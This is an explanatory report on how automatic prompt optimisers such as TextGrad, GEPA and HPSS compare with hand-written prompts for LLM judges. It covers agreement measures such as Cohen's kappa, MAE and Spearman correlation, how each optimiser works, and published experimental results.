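# Automatic prompt optimisation compared with hand-written prompts for LLM judges

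## What is a judge prompt, and how is its accuracy measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges when no simple program can check an output, such as a summary or a chat reply, and paying people to read every output would be too expensive. The judge's instructions, called the judge prompt, set out what to look for, what scale to use and how to report the result. Developers want the judge's verdicts to match people's, and changing the prompt can make the match considerably better or worse.

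People wrote the early judge prompts by hand. Researchers have since built prompt optimisers, such as TextGrad and GEPA, which propose new wordings, score them on human-labelled examples, and keep some of them. Whether an optimiser produces a better judge prompt than a careful person depends heavily on which hand-written prompt the experimenters chose for comparison and how they measured agreement, both of which vary widely between studies.

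Most judges do either single-answer scoring, where they give one output a number, or pairwise comparison, where they pick the better of two answers to the same question or declare a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used both to grade chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single-answer scoring can miss small differences between answers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, add yes/no questions and multiple-choice selection, and write all the variants as one formula, E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P produces the evaluation E from the material x combined with a context C, and a prompt optimiser changes only C.

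### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt has up to six parts: a role, criteria, a scale, steps, worked examples and an output format. Two templates from 2023, the MT-Bench prompt and the *G-EVAL* prompt, recur throughout the research on judges. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) wrote the *G-EVAL* prompt to evaluate summaries and dialogue.

| Part | MT-Bench, single answer | G-Eval, coherence of a summary |
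|---|---|---|
| Role | Impartial judge of an AI assistant's response | No named role, only the task of rating one summary on one criterion |
| Criteria | Six factors, such as relevance and depth, without definitions | A definition of coherence |
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Steps | A short explanation, then the rating | Read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score |
| Worked examples | None | None |
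| Output format | A number in double square brackets | A form with a blank for the score |

The MT-Bench prompt doesn't explain what separates a 6 from a 7, so the judge has to use its own standard. The pairwise version also includes warnings such as "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." These warnings do not always work. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore order. Adding three worked examples raised consistency to 77.5%, but it also made each call about four times as expensive and might have introduced new biases, so the default prompt has no examples.

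G-Eval's prompt is only partly hand-written. People wrote the task introduction and the criteria, and a language model then wrote the evaluation steps from them. Models tend to answer in whole numbers, which produces many ties, so Liu and colleagues multiply each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it and add up the results. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4 returns 3.4. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) still uses the G-Eval template, applying it to SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. It copies the criteria word for word from SummEval's definitions so that the judge has the same wording as the expert raters had.

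Judge prompts can be much shorter. The one in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) has a one-line role, a 1–5 scale with labels only at the two ends, a criterion and a request for a single number. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) listed eight features that a designer can vary in *HPSS*, including the scale, the number of examples and the order of the components, and counted 12,960 combinations. That is too many to try by hand, which is a fair argument for automating at least part of the search.

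### What counts as a baseline

Researchers use "baseline" for at least three things: a one-line seed prompt, a published template, and a prompt that experts have revised against labelled cases.

The seed prompt is the text an optimiser starts from. It is often only a sentence or two, and experimenters sometimes make it bad on purpose. In *ESPO* (2026), a comparison of optimisers on several tasks, the seed for classifying the sentiment of tweets told the model to lean towards "negative". The weak seeds averaged 31.12%, and the prompts that GEPA made from them averaged 70.91%. This is a useful test of whether an optimiser can recover from a bad start, but much of the 40-point gain reflects how bad the start was. A short prompt can also perform nearly as well as a longer one. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to score summaries from 1 to 5 on each criterion, its scores had a correlation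 of 0.479 with the human ratings, compared with 0.514 for the full G-Eval template.

Published templates such as MT-Bench and G-Eval are a more demanding baseline, though how demanding depends on the template. Wen and colleagues tested several on SummEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With one generation per summary, the MT-Bench prompt reached an average correlation of 0.432 with human ratings. CloserLook, which asks for an analysis before the rating, reached 0.517 under the same condition when human-scored examples were added. An optimised prompt that reached 0.50 would therefore beat the MT-Bench prompt but not CloserLook with examples. Some of these baselines also contain little human-written text. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) started from a G-Eval prompt whose steps a software package had generated from a description of the criteria, and used the same prompt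 as its fixed baseline.

An expert-revised prompt takes far more work. People run the judge on cases they have already labelled, read the disagreements, change the wording and try again. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 such revisions of one judge prompt, checked against 120 reviews by six of the paper's co-authors. An AI agent proposed many of the edits, and the researchers rejected those that produced the right score for the wrong reason. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer effort on a related task, labelling tutoring transcripts. Two experts met weekly for six months to revise the codebook, which defines each label and gives the rules for applying it.

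Beating a one-line seed prompt is little evidence of how an optimised prompt would compare with one of these. The seed leaves out the rules people used to decide the hard cases, and agreement tends to rise once a person or program writes those rules down. Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) measured how much a person can add this way in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*. Their models had to decide whether one concept is essential to another, which is labelling rather than judging. They were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Compared with a one-sentence prompt, guidelines and reasoning from the annotators' discussions raised F1 by 0.06 to 0.09 in all four model set-ups. An optimiser that started from the one-sentence prompt would have had to gain that much just to match the human-written guidance.

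*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though its prompt directs a research agent, not a judge. The optimised prompt scored 0.083 higher than the starting prompt on 100 new tasks. A plain list of rules achieved 0.047 of that gain, and the remaining 0.036 was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper calls the list a hand-written recipe, but the researchers made it by deleting memorised answers from the optimised prompt, so it is weak evidence that a person would have found those rules unaided.

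The experts' version is not always the best available either. In the tutoring study, models using the six-month codebook matched the experts' labels 57.8% of the time. He and colleagues then had experts label and explain cases on which several models disagreed, and a model used those explanations to revise the codebook. With the revised codebook, which took a few more hours of expert time, agreement rose to 64.9%. Two automatic optimisers that worked without expert labels did worse than the original codebook.

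### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge and the people give the same label. Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people call 80 of 100 answers acceptable, and the judge accepts 74 of those 80 and rejects 10 of the other 20. Its accuracy is 84%, even though it accepts half of the unacceptable answers.

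| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| People reject | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 74 + 10 = 84 answers, an accuracy of 84%, but it accepts half of the bad answers. A judge that accepted every answer would score 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall acceptance rates but chose which answers to accept at random. Here people accept 80% of the answers and the judge accepts 84%, so by chance they would both accept 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672 of the answers and both reject 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032. Chance agreement is 0.672 + 0.032 = 0.704, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.46. For the judge that accepts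 everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is 0.

The judge in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* ended with about 80% agreement on whether to accept or reject a text, but its kappa was 0.55, up from 0.37. Kappa for the same prompt could also vary by about 0.13 from one run to the next, so a small improvement measured once is weak evidence that a prompt is better.

Scores on a scale need other measures. Spearman correlation compares how the judge and people rank the items. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. With no ties among n items, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score, so lower is better. Kleinkop and colleagues used MAE to compare their judge with the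 average of three human ratings on a 1–5 scale.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the MAE is a full point. That judge is fine for ranking systems but unsuitable for enforcing a pass mark of 4, because it would pass the answer that people scored 3. Now suppose people give 90 answers a 4 and ten answers a 1, and a judge gives all of them a 4. Its MAE is only 0.3, but it cannot rank the answers because it scores them all the same. An optimiser improves whichever measure its designers choose, and that may not improve another measure.

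### Training, validation and test sets

An experiment with an optimiser needs labelled examples for three purposes. The optimiser uses the training set to find errors and propose new prompts, and the validation set to choose among those prompts. The experimenters use the test set only once, at the end, to measure the accuracy of the chosen prompt. Itoku and colleagues divided their labelled pairs equally among the three sets. Wen and colleagues used half of each data set for testing and the rest for validation.

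The test set is necessary because the winning prompt's validation score is partly due to luck. The relevant measure is the held-out gain, which is the improvement over the seed prompt on examples that were not used to write or choose the new one. Leaks can distort this measure, since an optimiser may copy a labelled example into the prompt. *CALICO* (2026), a system for annotating text, therefore searches each final prompt for word-for-word copies of validation or test examples.

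Prompts revised by hand should also be tested on new cases. An expert who rewrites a prompt after reading 50 disagreements has used those cases as training data, and needs others to find out whether the rewrite helped. Hand-revised prompts do not always get this test. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reviewers were still adding and discussing reviews while the judge prompt changed, so the paper describes its kappa figures as illustrative.

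### Disagreement among human raters

All of these measures treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree about what it should be. In Itoku and colleagues' study, the four annotators initially agreed unanimously on only 22% of the concept pairs, and reaching a consensus took about 50 hours. Zheng and colleagues found that two human raters agreed on first-turn answers in MT-Bench 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. GPT-4 agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 85% and 66%.

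A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. No prompt can raise a judge's agreement above 70% on that question. Labels that combine several raters are steadier, but the measured accuracy also depends on how they are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

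Kleinkop and colleagues therefore advise reading a judge's agreement relative to the agreement among the annotators, where that figure is available. Agreement among annotators differs widely between tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts who checked answers to professional questions against a list of criteria had a kappa of 0.589 with each other, and the best LLM judge averaged 0.605 with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 LLM judges, the human raters averaged 0.801 among themselves. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 would agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other on the *PRBench* task, but would be well below the human level on the *Judge's Verdict* task.

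## How do TextGrad and other optimisers rewrite a judge prompt?

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve earlier prompt optimisers by how they propose, score and keep prompts. The optimisers differ mainly in what they give the model that writes new prompts and in how they choose which prompts to keep for the next round. The model may receive criticism of past errors, a list of past scores, or only a description of the task.

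### TextGrad step by step

TextGrad is a software library that improves a piece of text by having a language model criticise the results the text produced. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, applied it to many kinds of text, including computer code and molecules written as strings. For a judge prompt p and a case x, one round has four steps:

1. The judge labels a minibatch, which is a small random sample of training cases. Its verdict on each case is v = LLM(p + x), where + joins two pieces of text. The program compares v with the human label to produce an evaluation, L.
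2. A language model criticises each verdict. The notation is ∂L/∂v = ∇LLM(v, L), where ∇LLM stands for a call to the critic model with v and L in its prompt.
3. The critic model turns that criticism into suggested edits to the judge prompt: ∂L/∂p = ∇LLM(p, v, ∂L/∂v). TextGrad's standing instructions tell the model to give advice at this stage and not to write a new version.
4. A model rewrites the prompt: p_new = TGD.step(p, ∂L/∂p), where TGD stands for "textual gradient descent". This call contains the current prompt and all the suggestions from the minibatch, and its output replaces the prompt.

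With a minibatch of three cases, a round takes at most ten model calls: three verdicts, three criticisms, three sets of suggestions and one rewrite. In their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues then scored each new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if it did better than the previous one. This check uses far more calls than the rewriting, because the model must answer every validation case again in each round.

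TextGrad's instructions to the critic and the rewriter are hand-written and do not change from task to task. *metaTextGrad* (2025) treats this as a weakness and proposes optimising the optimiser too.

### Which parts of the calculus are only names

The symbols come from the calculus used to train neural networks, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the comparison as "a metaphor". Each term stands for an operation on text:

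| Term | In calculus | In TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Numbers showing how fast the error changes with each parameter | A written criticism |
| Chain rule | Multiplies derivatives together | Puts one criticism into the prompt that asks for the next |
| Sum over a minibatch | Adds the gradients | Joins the criticisms with line breaks |
| Descent step | Subtracts a multiple of the gradient | Asks a model to rewrite the text using the criticisms |
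| Momentum | Carries over part of earlier gradients | Shows the model earlier versions of the text |

For a smooth function, a small enough step against a non-zero gradient always reduces the error. A written criticism has no magnitude and doesn't determine how large the resulting edit will be. No theorem guarantees that following it will help, so that has to be tested by experiment.

TextGrad borrows its way of tracking feedback from software that computes derivatives. In a system with several model calls, it works backwards from the final error and collects criticism of each part in turn. A judge is usually one call with one prompt, so this tracking adds little.

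The feedback can also be irrelevant. In one sample prompt printed with the paper, a model correctly counts eight animals, but the feedback is to shorten the answer so that the program checking it will run faster. TextGrad's instructions to the rewriter include a warning that the feedback may be noisy.

### A worked update

Take the judge from the earlier example, which accepted 74 of the 80 answers that people accepted but rejected only 10 of the 20 that people rejected. Suppose it checks replies from a shop's support chatbot and that those 100 replies are the validation set. Its prompt, like everything else in this example, is invented:

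> You are checking replies from a shop's support chatbot. Decide whether the reply is acceptable. Write ACCEPT or REJECT.

The optimiser draws three cases from a separate training set, and the judge gets two right. In the third, a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she has already used. The chatbot thanks her and explains how to print a returns label, but doesn't say whether the shop takes back used items. The judge accepts the reply, but the human label is "reject".

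The critic model compares the verdict with the label and writes: "The verdict should have been REJECT. The reply is polite and its instructions are correct, but it does not answer the customer's question." It has to infer this reason, because the label records only that people rejected the reply. It then suggests an edit: "The prompt does not define 'acceptable'. Tell the judge to identify the question and to reject replies that leave it unanswered." The rewriter produces a new prompt:

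> You are checking replies from a shop's support chatbot. First identify what the customer asked. Accept the reply only if it answers that question directly and correctly. Reject a polite or accurate reply that leaves the question unanswered. Write ACCEPT or REJECT.

On the 100 validation replies, the judge now gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 71 | 9 | 80 |
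| People reject | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 84% to 86%, so the new prompt passes the gate. Cohen's kappa rises more, from 0.46 to 0.59, because the judge now catches 15 of the 20 bad replies. It also wrongly rejects three more good ones, so the net gain is only two correct verdicts in 100, which could easily be luck. Perhaps the three good replies asked for an order number before answering, and the judge rejected them because of the word "directly" in the prompt. If a later minibatch includes a case like that, the critic may suggest an exception, which would add another sentence to the prompt.

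The seed prompt in this example had no criteria, and a person who read the same kettle case could have written the same rule.

A rewrite can also damage parts of the prompt that already work. If the model changed the last sentence to ask for a short explanation, the program that reads the verdicts might fail. TextGrad lets users state a constraint in words and adds it to the rewriter's instructions, though models follow such constraints less reliably as their number grows. SPLICE, a recent optimiser by Acharya and colleagues, divides the prompt into sections and prevents any edit to the ones a user has frozen, but new text elsewhere can still change how the model applies a frozen section. SPLICE also subtracts a length penalty of λ × max(0, new length / original length − 1) from the prompt's score. With λ = 0.05, a prompt twice as long as the original must score five points higher to match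 it.

### The 2024 experiment

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested prompt rewriting on reasoning problems, not on judging. The tasks were counting objects in a list, sorting words alphabetically, and solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model gpt-3.5-turbo answered the questions, and the stronger gpt-4o supplied the feedback. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. TextGrad ran for 12 rounds with three training cases in each, so it used at most 36 cases to propose changes.

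The seed prompt told the model to think step by step. In the samples the paper prints, it also specified how to format the answer. The other comparison was with an optimiser from DSPy, a framework for building and optimising language-model programs. This optimiser left the instructions unchanged and added up to eight worked examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Seed prompt | DSPy, worked examples | TextGrad, rewritten instructions |
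|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

TextGrad beat the seed prompt on all three tasks, but beat DSPy only on counting, by about seven of 100 questions. Its rewritten instructions were fairly general. Those for GSM8K were to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check the calculations. Adding DSPy's examples to TextGrad's GSM8K prompt raised accuracy slightly, to 82.1%.

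Nobody compared these prompts with one that a person had revised against the model's errors. The only LLM judge in the experiment was a copy of gpt-4o that checked the word-sorting answers, and its hand-written prompt stayed fixed. *Nature* published a journal version of the work, *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025).

### ProTeGi and beam search

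TextGrad follows a single line of prompts, so one misleading criticism can waste a round. ProTeGi, an earlier method from which TextGrad took the term "textual gradient", explores several lines at once. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), it runs for six rounds and keeps a "beam" of four prompts. For each prompt, a model reads the errors from a minibatch of 64 cases in groups of four and writes four criticisms per group. Each criticism leads to one edited prompt and two paraphrases of it. The program then randomly draws eight of these new prompts for each parent, or 32 from a full beam, and chooses four of them for the next round.

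Scoring all 32 candidates on every training case would be expensive. ProTeGi therefore treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. In one version, the program always tests the prompt with the highest value of

Q(p) + c√(ln t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of cases it has been tested on, t counts the selection steps, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for prompts with few tests: at any given step, it is twice as large for a prompt tested on 10 cases as for one tested on 40. Pryzant and colleagues allowed between 12 and 50 test cases per candidate, and most of the algorithms they tried did better with more.

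ProTeGi's tasks were closer to judging than TextGrad's. The model had to decide whether a text was hate speech, sarcasm, a false statement or an attempt to make a chatbot break its rules. ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts, which were short task descriptions, by 15.3% on average. The published figures use the best test score among the prompts in the final beam, so they are somewhat optimistic. In a separate test on three of the tasks, keeping one prompt per round instead of four lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.04, a small difference with only 150 test cases. ProTeGi discards the parent prompts after each round, so it can lose a good prompt if none of the edits improve on it.

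### OPRO and its list of past scores

OPRO generates new prompts without written criticism. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a model the 20 best prompts so far, ordered from worst to best, each with its training accuracy. They added three sample cases and asked for a new prompt with a higher score. Each round, OPRO requests eight new prompts this way, scores them and updates the list. It runs for 200 rounds by default.

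The best-known prompt written by an optimiser is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.8% for the hand-written "Let's think step by step." Both prompts are single sentences placed before the model's answer, so we can learn little from this comparison about judge prompts with several criteria.

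The method depends on the model identifying what the better prompts have in common, which can be difficult because prompts with similar meanings can score differently. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5% on the same test. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines that instruction with "Let's think step by step", but scored only 49.4%. In the shop example, OPRO's list would include the current prompt's score of 84%, but not the unanswered question about the kettle. The model would be given that case only if it happened to be one of the three samples.

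### Choosing worked examples, and MIPROv2

An optimiser can also keep the instructions and add worked examples to the prompt. The DSPy optimiser in the TextGrad experiment chose its examples by a method called bootstrapping. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes this method in detail. For a judge, the optimiser would run the judge on training cases and save the ones where its verdict matched the human label, along with the judge's reasoning. It would then form several random sets of these cases, score the judge with each set in its prompt, and keep the best set.

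The judge's own reasoning is used as the explanation for each example, so nobody has to write one. But a case can be used only if the judge already gets it right, which excludes the cases it most needs to improve on. A stronger model can label those instead, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o this way for their two harder tasks.

The optimiser MIPRO searches over instructions and examples together. It first builds a pool of example sets by bootstrapping. It then has a model write a pool of instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the examples. Both pools then stay fixed while MIPRO searches for the best combination. DSPy users now run a later version, MIPROv2.

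The search is Bayesian, so it uses past scores to estimate which choices are promising. It favours choices that are more common in combinations that scored well than in those that scored badly. Each trial uses only a minibatch, so its score is noisy. At regular intervals MIPRO therefore runs the combinations with the best average scores on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those. Because the pool is fixed, the search can't use the scores to write a better instruction. In the shop example, it would find the rule about unanswered questions only if the model had happened to include it at the start.

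Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that choosing examples for a prompt usually helped more than rewriting its instructions. Two of their tasks show when each approach works, though both used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and neither involved judging.

| Test score (%) | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease from 13 measurements | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
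| Answering questions under special format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

The seed prompt for heart disease gave no criteria for a diagnosis. The instruction writer failed to work them out, but the examples provided enough information to triple the score. The other task's rules depended on the type of answer, such as a person, a date or a place, and a few examples could not cover them all. A judge prompt with many exceptions is more like this second task. However, people had written the second task's rules into its seed prompt, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues say their optimisers could not yet infer all of a task's rules without such help.

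With newer models, optimising the instructions may now matter more than adding examples. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared optimisers on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. Starting from simple seed prompts that averaged 53.0%, MIPROv2 reached 58.7% with instructions and examples, TextGrad reached 59.1%, and their own method, GEPA, reached 65.2% with instructions alone. The tasks included mathematics, question answering and following instructions, but not judging. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. Shorter prompts make a judge cheaper to run, because the developer pays for the whole prompt each time the judge reads an answer.

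### GEPA

GEPA combines written feedback like TextGrad's with a different rule for choosing which prompt to revise. It divides the labelled data into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round, it runs a prompt on a minibatch from the feedback set. A model then reads the inputs, outputs, scores and any written comments, and proposes a revision. GEPA reruns the same minibatch with the revised prompt. If the score improves, it runs the new prompt on the full validation set and adds it to the pool; otherwise it drops the revision. Checking the minibatch first saves many calls, but validation still accounts for most of them.

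GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise by comparing the prompts' scores on each validation case. Suppose there are five cases and three prompts. Prompt A gets cases 1 to 4 right, prompt B gets cases 1 to 3 right, and prompt C gets only cases 1 and 5 right. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every case, but keeps C, because no other prompt gets case 5 right. It then picks A with probability 4/6 and C with probability 2/6, in proportion to the number of cases on which each has the best or joint-best score. An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the best average would pick A every time, but C may contain a rule that A lacks, and a revision of C may build on it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

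Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by replacing only that part of GEPA. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the seed prompts averaged 48.8%. Always revising the best prompt gave 54.9%, a beam of four gave 54.0%, and GEPA's rule gave 61.3%. So about half of GEPA's improvement over the seed prompts came from how it chooses which prompt to revise. GEPA can also merge two prompts by combining separate components of a larger system, but this doesn't work for a judge with a single prompt.

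GEPA can use reviewers' written reasons for rejecting an answer as well as their labels. It can pass these comments to the model that revises the prompt, so that model doesn't have to infer why the answer was rejected. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used similar feedback on a task close to judging, deciding whether a clinical note contains an error. For each note with an error, the feedback included the wrong sentence and its correction. GEPA drew the revising model's feedback from 2,189 training notes and used the 574 validation notes only to choose among prompts.

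With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 0.669 under the benchmark's published prompt to 0.785 under the optimised one. Annotators had deliberately inserted the errors into the notes, so each one had an exact correction. Few sets of human judgements come with such precise explanations, so GEPA may get less detailed feedback on an ordinary judging task.

### HPSS

HPSS is the only one of these methods designed specifically for judges. It chooses among ready-made options for the eight features that Wen and colleagues identified. For example, the scoring scale can run from 1 to 3, 5, 10, 50 or 100. The prompt can contain 0, 3, 5 or 10 human-scored examples, and its criteria can be human-written, written by the judge model, or absent. The task description, evaluation rules and material to be judged can go in any order.

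The search starts from the MT-Bench prompt and changes one feature at a time. There are 20 such changes, so this stage takes 21 runs on the validation set, including one for the original prompt. The results give each option an "advantage", A, which estimates how much better the judge does with that option than with an average option for the same feature. HPSS then keeps the best combinations and varies them. For each possible change, it calculates

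B = A(new option) − A(current option) + λ√(ln t / M),

where t is the number of search steps so far, M is how often the new option has appeared, and λ is a constant. As in ProTeGi, the last term favours options with few trials. HPSS picks a change with probability proportional to exp(B/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the choice on the changes with the highest B. At other times it jumps to the untested combination whose advantages have the highest total. That total assumes that the features act independently, which may be wrong, but HPSS checks each combination on the validation set before keeping it.

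The whole search takes 71 validation runs, about 0.5% of the 12,960 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it costs about $8 per criterion.

HPSS and TextGrad can correct different faults. HPSS could show that the judge agrees more closely with people on a 10-point scale, or when the rules come after the text. TextGrad would test those changes only if a criticism happened to suggest them. But no step in HPSS uses the content of the judge's mistakes, so HPSS could not derive a rule about unanswered questions from the kettle case.

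### The methods compared

The figures below are based on the settings in the published experiments, which used different tasks and models, so they are only a rough guide to how much computation each method needs. Most are counts of calls to the model whose prompt is being optimised, and leave out the calls used to write criticisms and new prompts.

| Method | What guides new prompts | Which prompts it keeps | Labelled data | Cost |
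|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Criticism of errors | The new prompt, if it beats the previous one on validation | 50–200 training and 100–300 validation cases | About 1,200–3,600 calls |
| ProTeGi | Criticism of errors, plus paraphrases | The best four new prompts, chosen by a bandit method | Training cases, in minibatches of 64 | Up to 1,600 calls a round to compare candidates, for six rounds |
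| OPRO | The 20 best prompts and their scores | The 20 best by training accuracy | About 260 training cases for GSM8K | Up to about 420,000 calls over 200 rounds |
| Example selection (DSPy) | Cases the model already gets right | The best of 10 sets of examples | Same cases as TextGrad | About 1,000–3,000 calls to compare sets, then a longer prompt on every later call |
| MIPRO | Summaries of the data and task, plus bootstrapped examples | The best fully tested combination from a fixed pool | Up to 500 training cases | Equivalent of 20–50 passes through the training set |
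| GEPA | Criticism of errors, with reviewers' comments if available | Prompts that are best on at least one validation case; returns the best average | Separate feedback and validation sets | About 1,800–7,100 runs |
| HPSS | Estimated advantage of each option | The best few combinations on validation | Half of each data set, for validation | 71 validation runs, about $8 per criterion |

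## Do optimised judge prompts match human labels better than hand-written ones?

Optimised judge prompts beat hand-written ones in most published comparisons, but the margin shrinks as the hand-written prompt improves. In one experiment, the correlation with human ratings was 0.109 higher for prompts found by HPSS than for the MT-Bench template. The difference was only 0.038 against a stronger template with human-scored examples and 20 answers per text.

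Six studies compare optimised and hand-written prompts directly. Their hand-written prompts range from a bare request for a score to a rubric that describes every level of five scales.

### Short starting prompts

Zhen, Zheng and colleagues built a judge for a health-coaching chatbot, whose replies only people with coaching expertise could score. Labels were therefore expensive. The optimiser in Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, starts with no labels and picks the cases that people should label next. For each unlabelled case x it calculates an uncertainty score,

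U(x) = Var_temp(x) + Var_rephrase(x).

The first term is how much the judge's score varies with the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The second is how much the score varies when the program paraphrases the text. The optimiser selects a batch of cases that have high uncertainty and cover a range of topics. People label the batch, and a model then criticises and rewrites the prompt, much as in TextGrad.

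Zhen and colleagues tested this on the coaching replies and on SummEval, with four judge models from 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing, and ran 15 rounds, by which time people had labelled half of the training cases. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score. Averaged over five runs, the rewritten prompts had lower test error than the seed prompt, even when the cases to label were chosen at random. Choosing cases by uncertainty mainly reduced the number of labels needed, to about 16% of the training cases, while the other methods needed 32–50% to reach similar accuracy.

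The seed prompt was very weak. For SummEval, it gave the judge an article and a summary and asked for a consistency score "between 0 and 5" without defining consistency, whereas SummEval's raters used a scale from 1 to 5. This mismatch raises squared error even if the judge ranks the summaries perfectly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the right scale, which a person could have copied from the rating instructions.

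In some runs, the error rose again in later rounds. Zhen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping after about five rounds. They don't describe a separate validation set for choosing when to stop. If they used the test results to choose, the errors they report are somewhat too low.

Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, started from task instructions without worked examples. Their data came from products of their employer, the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, and consisted of answers from two question-answering systems and topics that a program had assigned to customer messages. The four data sets contained between 100 and 1,250 cases, with 11 criteria in total, and the judge was GPT-4o. Jang and Silavong used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, optimising on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part had served as the test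 set.

The paper tested two optimisers, DSPy and AdalFlow, a library built on TextGrad. According to its summary, rewriting only the instructions improved agreement with people by 27% on average. The average gain was about 7% for DSPy and about 48% for AdalFlow. The 27% figure is misleading because some of the starting correlations were close to zero. With AdalFlow, for example, the correlation for one criterion rose from 0.045 to 0.154, a gain of 242%, but the judge was still poor.

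The correlations are more informative. Nine of the criteria used numerical scores, which Jang and Silavong compared by Pearson correlation. This measure is like Spearman correlation but uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

| Average correlation with human scores, nine criteria | DSPy | AdalFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 0.370 | 0.302 |
| Rewritten instructions | 0.373 | 0.351 |
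| Rewritten instructions, plus a mix of human-labelled and model-generated examples | 0.404 | 0.393 |
| Seed instructions, plus human-labelled examples | 0.469 | 0.406 |
| Rewritten instructions, plus human-labelled examples | 0.492 | 0.423 |

DSPy's rewriting raised scores by only 0.003. AdalFlow's raised them by 0.049, but its rewritten prompts still did worse on average than DSPy's unoptimised ones. Both libraries started with identical instructions, but AdalFlow makes the judge answer in a strict format such as JSON, while DSPy lets it answer in ordinary language. Jang and Silavong think the strict format explains AdalFlow's lower scores. A person could have gained more by changing the output format than AdalFlow did by rewriting the instructions.

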